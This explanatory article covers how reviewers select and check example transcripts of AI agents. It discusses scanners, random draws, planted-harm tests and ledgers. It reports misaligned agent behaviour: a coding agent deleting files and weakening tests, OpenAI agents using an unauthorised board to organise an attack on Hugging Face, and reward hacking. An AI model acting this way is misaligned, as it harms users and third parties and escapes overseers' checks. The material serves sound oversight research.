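The reviewer should still draw the last three, but from the shortlist produced by the two-stage scan described earlier, which contained 45 runs, 13 of them deletions. Three draws from the whole pool would include a deletion only 0.6% of the time. If the selector shows six of the shortlisted deletions, 39 runs remain, including seven deletions, and three random draws from these have a 46% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would therefore have a substantial chance of catching a selector that showed the six mildest cases.

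None of the ten examples shows a deletion that the scanner missed, so the page also needs an upper bound on how many it missed, estimated by reading unflagged runs separately. This bound may matter more than any of the examples for a decision about catastrophic harm.

### How evaluators choose what to read

The guide by Dubois and colleagues, published in April 2026, comes from researchers at AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and several other organisations. Its seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results.

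For the exploration, the guide recommends drawing some transcripts at random and choosing others on purpose. Analysts should read runs of different lengths, from each score category, and on tasks where repeated attempts gave mixed results. With agents, they should also read runs that hit errors or token limits, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Those short successes could include some of the runs in which the coding agent weakened tests, because changing a test may be quicker than fixing a bug. The guide also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, which covers more runs but could miss a deletion in the middle.

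This advice is good for discovering what a pool contains, but it doesn't cover how to divide ten places. Dubois and colleagues also want analysts to use examples only to communicate findings based on statistics for the whole set.

Their worked example shows why people should keep reading transcripts after a scanner seems to work. A model had scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers found from the low-scoring transcripts that it was refusing some of the work. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently. A language-model scanner with four categories of refusal then matched a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 samples. Yet when the researchers reviewed the results, they found agents that had abandoned a task by calling it unsolvable. The high agreement showed that the scanner followed their definition of refusal, but the definition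 did not mention this behaviour.

Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues released in October 2026, helps reviewers check such labels. It puts recorded events and a model's labels on one timeline and links each label to the turns it describes. In the run of almost 13 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. The five labels for research activity were identical for 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, while writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens.

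A reviewer can open those two outputs instead of searching hundreds of hours of text. But the agent may have formed more hypotheses than the labels show, because each output got only one main label and a hypothesis that came up during other work could go unrecorded. Pilditch and colleagues also stress that agreement between repeated passes doesn't make the labels correct.

With a run this long, the ten examples can be segments instead of whole runs. Four could come from the activities that used the most tokens, three from passages a scanner flagged, and three from a random draw. The random draw has to include the helper agents, which wrote 89% of the tokens. Transect labels each helper by the instructions it received, so the reviewer must open the helper's own record to see what it did.

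The rule for finding relevant transcripts can matter as much as the choice among them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had used an unauthorised message board in July. Many had used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion.

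To measure what was missing from the set of 285 transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the runs that produced them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR traced only three of those to runs in the set. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to six. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

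OpenAI then used a much simpler rule and supplied every run from the test and period in question whose text contained the board's address, 1,196 transcripts in all. METR repeated its check on the combined set of about 1,300. It traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that produced them, and attributed another six to agents in the set. METR could do this check because the board's messages were a separate record from the transcripts.

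Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long, so software had to do most of the reading. A language model went through the whole set twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time and rating each finding from 1 to 5. AI agents then read the highest-rated findings and a random sample of the others. The human investigators read mostly passages that these agents had pointed out, along with a few random ones. METR warns that the AI reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, so the anecdotes they selected may be too charitable. Reading more random passages would have helped the investigators detect such a bias, but they would have spent more time on less eventful material.

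### What AI auditors gain from transcripts

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether records of past behaviour help AI models that audit other models. Neither used human readers, but both suggest ways to test a selection of examples meant for people.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, a program in which an auditor model invents a situation and tries to provoke a certain behaviour in a target model. Three other models then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. Some auditors received transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, and could request transcripts with or without the behaviour. Others received a real codebase as inspiration, and the rest received nothing extra. The table gives average scores for reward hacking, which here means using improper workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Nearly every average comes from 20 audits.

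| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The auditors that received the transcripts had also received the benchmark's abstract, a paragraph describing what it tests. Most of the large increase remained when the researchers supplied the abstract without any transcripts. The transcripts had no clear effect when the auditors worked from another team's description of reward hacking, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

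The same confusion could arise with human reviewers. Someone who reads ten labelled runs and then describes the agent accurately may have learned everything from the labels. To find out what the transcripts contributed, a selector needs a comparison group that sees only the labels and counts.

The second study, *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to compress each of 900 trajectories into a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions in about 1,100 tokens. The model wrote the ledgers without access to the rules they would later be checked against. A reader then received one rule at a time, such as "do not email anyone the user has not mentioned", and rated how suspicious each ledger was.

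The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a run breaking the rule gets a higher rating than a run obeying it; guessing would score 0.5. On four of eight sets of rules, the ledger reader was significantly more accurate than the same model reading full trajectories, and on the other four the difference was not significant. For rules that depend on several facts at once, its AUC on one benchmark was 0.777, compared with 0.706 for the same model and 0.713 for a larger one when both read full trajectories. Most of this advantage came from the rule about email recipients.

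Ledgers suit reviewers who think of new questions while reading. In that benchmark, checking one rule took about 2,100 tokens with a ledger and 30,000 with the full trajectory. For 10,000 runs of similar length, writing the ledgers would take about 320 million tokens. Checking all the runs for each new question would then take about 21 million tokens instead of 300 million.

The savings depend on the ledger containing the right details. In a check of 611 actions, the ledgers recorded the recipient, amount or file together with the action only 71% of the time. At that rate, about six of the coding agent's 20 deletions would appear without the path that distinguishes them from harmless clean-ups. Ledgers also did worse than full trajectories when a rule concerned the contents of messages and when the evidence lay in long computer outputs (AUC of 0.770 compared with 0.896).

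Giving the reader more material did not reliably help. Adding the full action log to the ledger lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.691 for rules that combine several facts. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original trajectories and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

### Testing the finished selection

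A selection can fail because the selector missed something, because the reviewer misread the examples, or because the selection answers the wrong question. The five tests below are designed to catch different failures. The thresholds are suggestions, and a reviewer facing a more dangerous agent might want stricter ones.

| Test | Pass criterion | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a harmful run in a copy of the pool | In 20 trials out of 20, the selection includes it and the reader notices it | The scanner or distance treats the harm as ordinary, or the reader overlooks it |
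| Have people predict what the agent does in unseen runs | They beat people who read ten random runs and people who saw only labels and counts | The chosen transcripts teach nothing extra about the agent |
| Change the representation or the random seed | The typical runs are closer to the pool than 95 of 100 random sets on a second measure, and a new seed gives the same answers to the written questions | The choice depends on an accident of one embedding or one draw |
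| Read 100 more random runs | None shows behaviour that matters to the decision and that the selection leaves out | The selector missed something fairly common |
| Compare the decision with one based on fuller evidence | The two agree as often as two fully informed reviewers agree with each other | The examples mislead, even though each one is genuine |

In the first test, each trial should use a different kind of harm, such as sending a password to an outside server. Each trial should plant only one run, because a scanner that catches 70% of such runs will almost certainly flag at least one of twenty planted copies but will miss a single copy 30% of the time. Success in all 20 trials shows, at 95% confidence, that the procedure works at least 86% of the time for harms like those planted. With one failure, the figure drops to 78%. Planted harm is often easier to spot than real harm, so a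 pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

The prediction test needs a balanced set of questions. If people predict random runs of the coding agent, they can get 82% right by always answering "it fixes the bug". Using five unseen runs of each behaviour, and stopping each transcript just before the decisive step, reduces the score for guessing to 25%. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each group needs about 35 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage. That is too many people to recruit for every selection, but a developer could test the selection procedure once and reuse it for later versions of the agent.

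Selecting again with a different seed or representation takes only computing time and a little reading. The new selection can contain different runs, because thousands of fixes may be almost interchangeable, but it should give the same picture of how the agent works and what harm it can do. Even if it does, the picture may be incomplete, since a scanner can miss the same six deletions every time.

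Reading a larger random sample of runs can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. If 100 random runs contain nothing important that the selection leaves out, such behaviour occurs in less than 3% of runs, at 95% confidence. The same sample can be used to check the printed counts. If 82% of the pool are fixes, the sample should usually contain between 74 and 90 fixes. But the sample has only an 18% chance of including a deletion, so it cannot replace the first test.

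The last test comes closest to what the reviewer needs, but it takes the most work. One reviewer sees the ten runs and their numbers, while another reads several hundred runs and studies the full counts. Agreement on one agent is weak evidence, because two people choosing at random among three options would agree a third of the time. A developer could repeat the comparison on ten earlier agents. If the reviewers agreed on all ten, the developer could be 95% confident that they agree at least 74% of the time.

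Some disagreements matter more than others. With the invented losses from the section on scenario reduction, wrongly granting full permissions loses 1.5 more hours per run than removing the permission to delete, and wrongly rejecting the agent loses 2.1 more. If two options have nearly equal losses, it makes little difference which one the reviewer picks. The test should therefore record how many disagreements there are and how much each one adds to the loss.

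A selector who changes the procedure after a failed test should repeat the test with new planted runs, new questions or new readers. Otherwise the procedure may improve only on the cases that exposed the problem.
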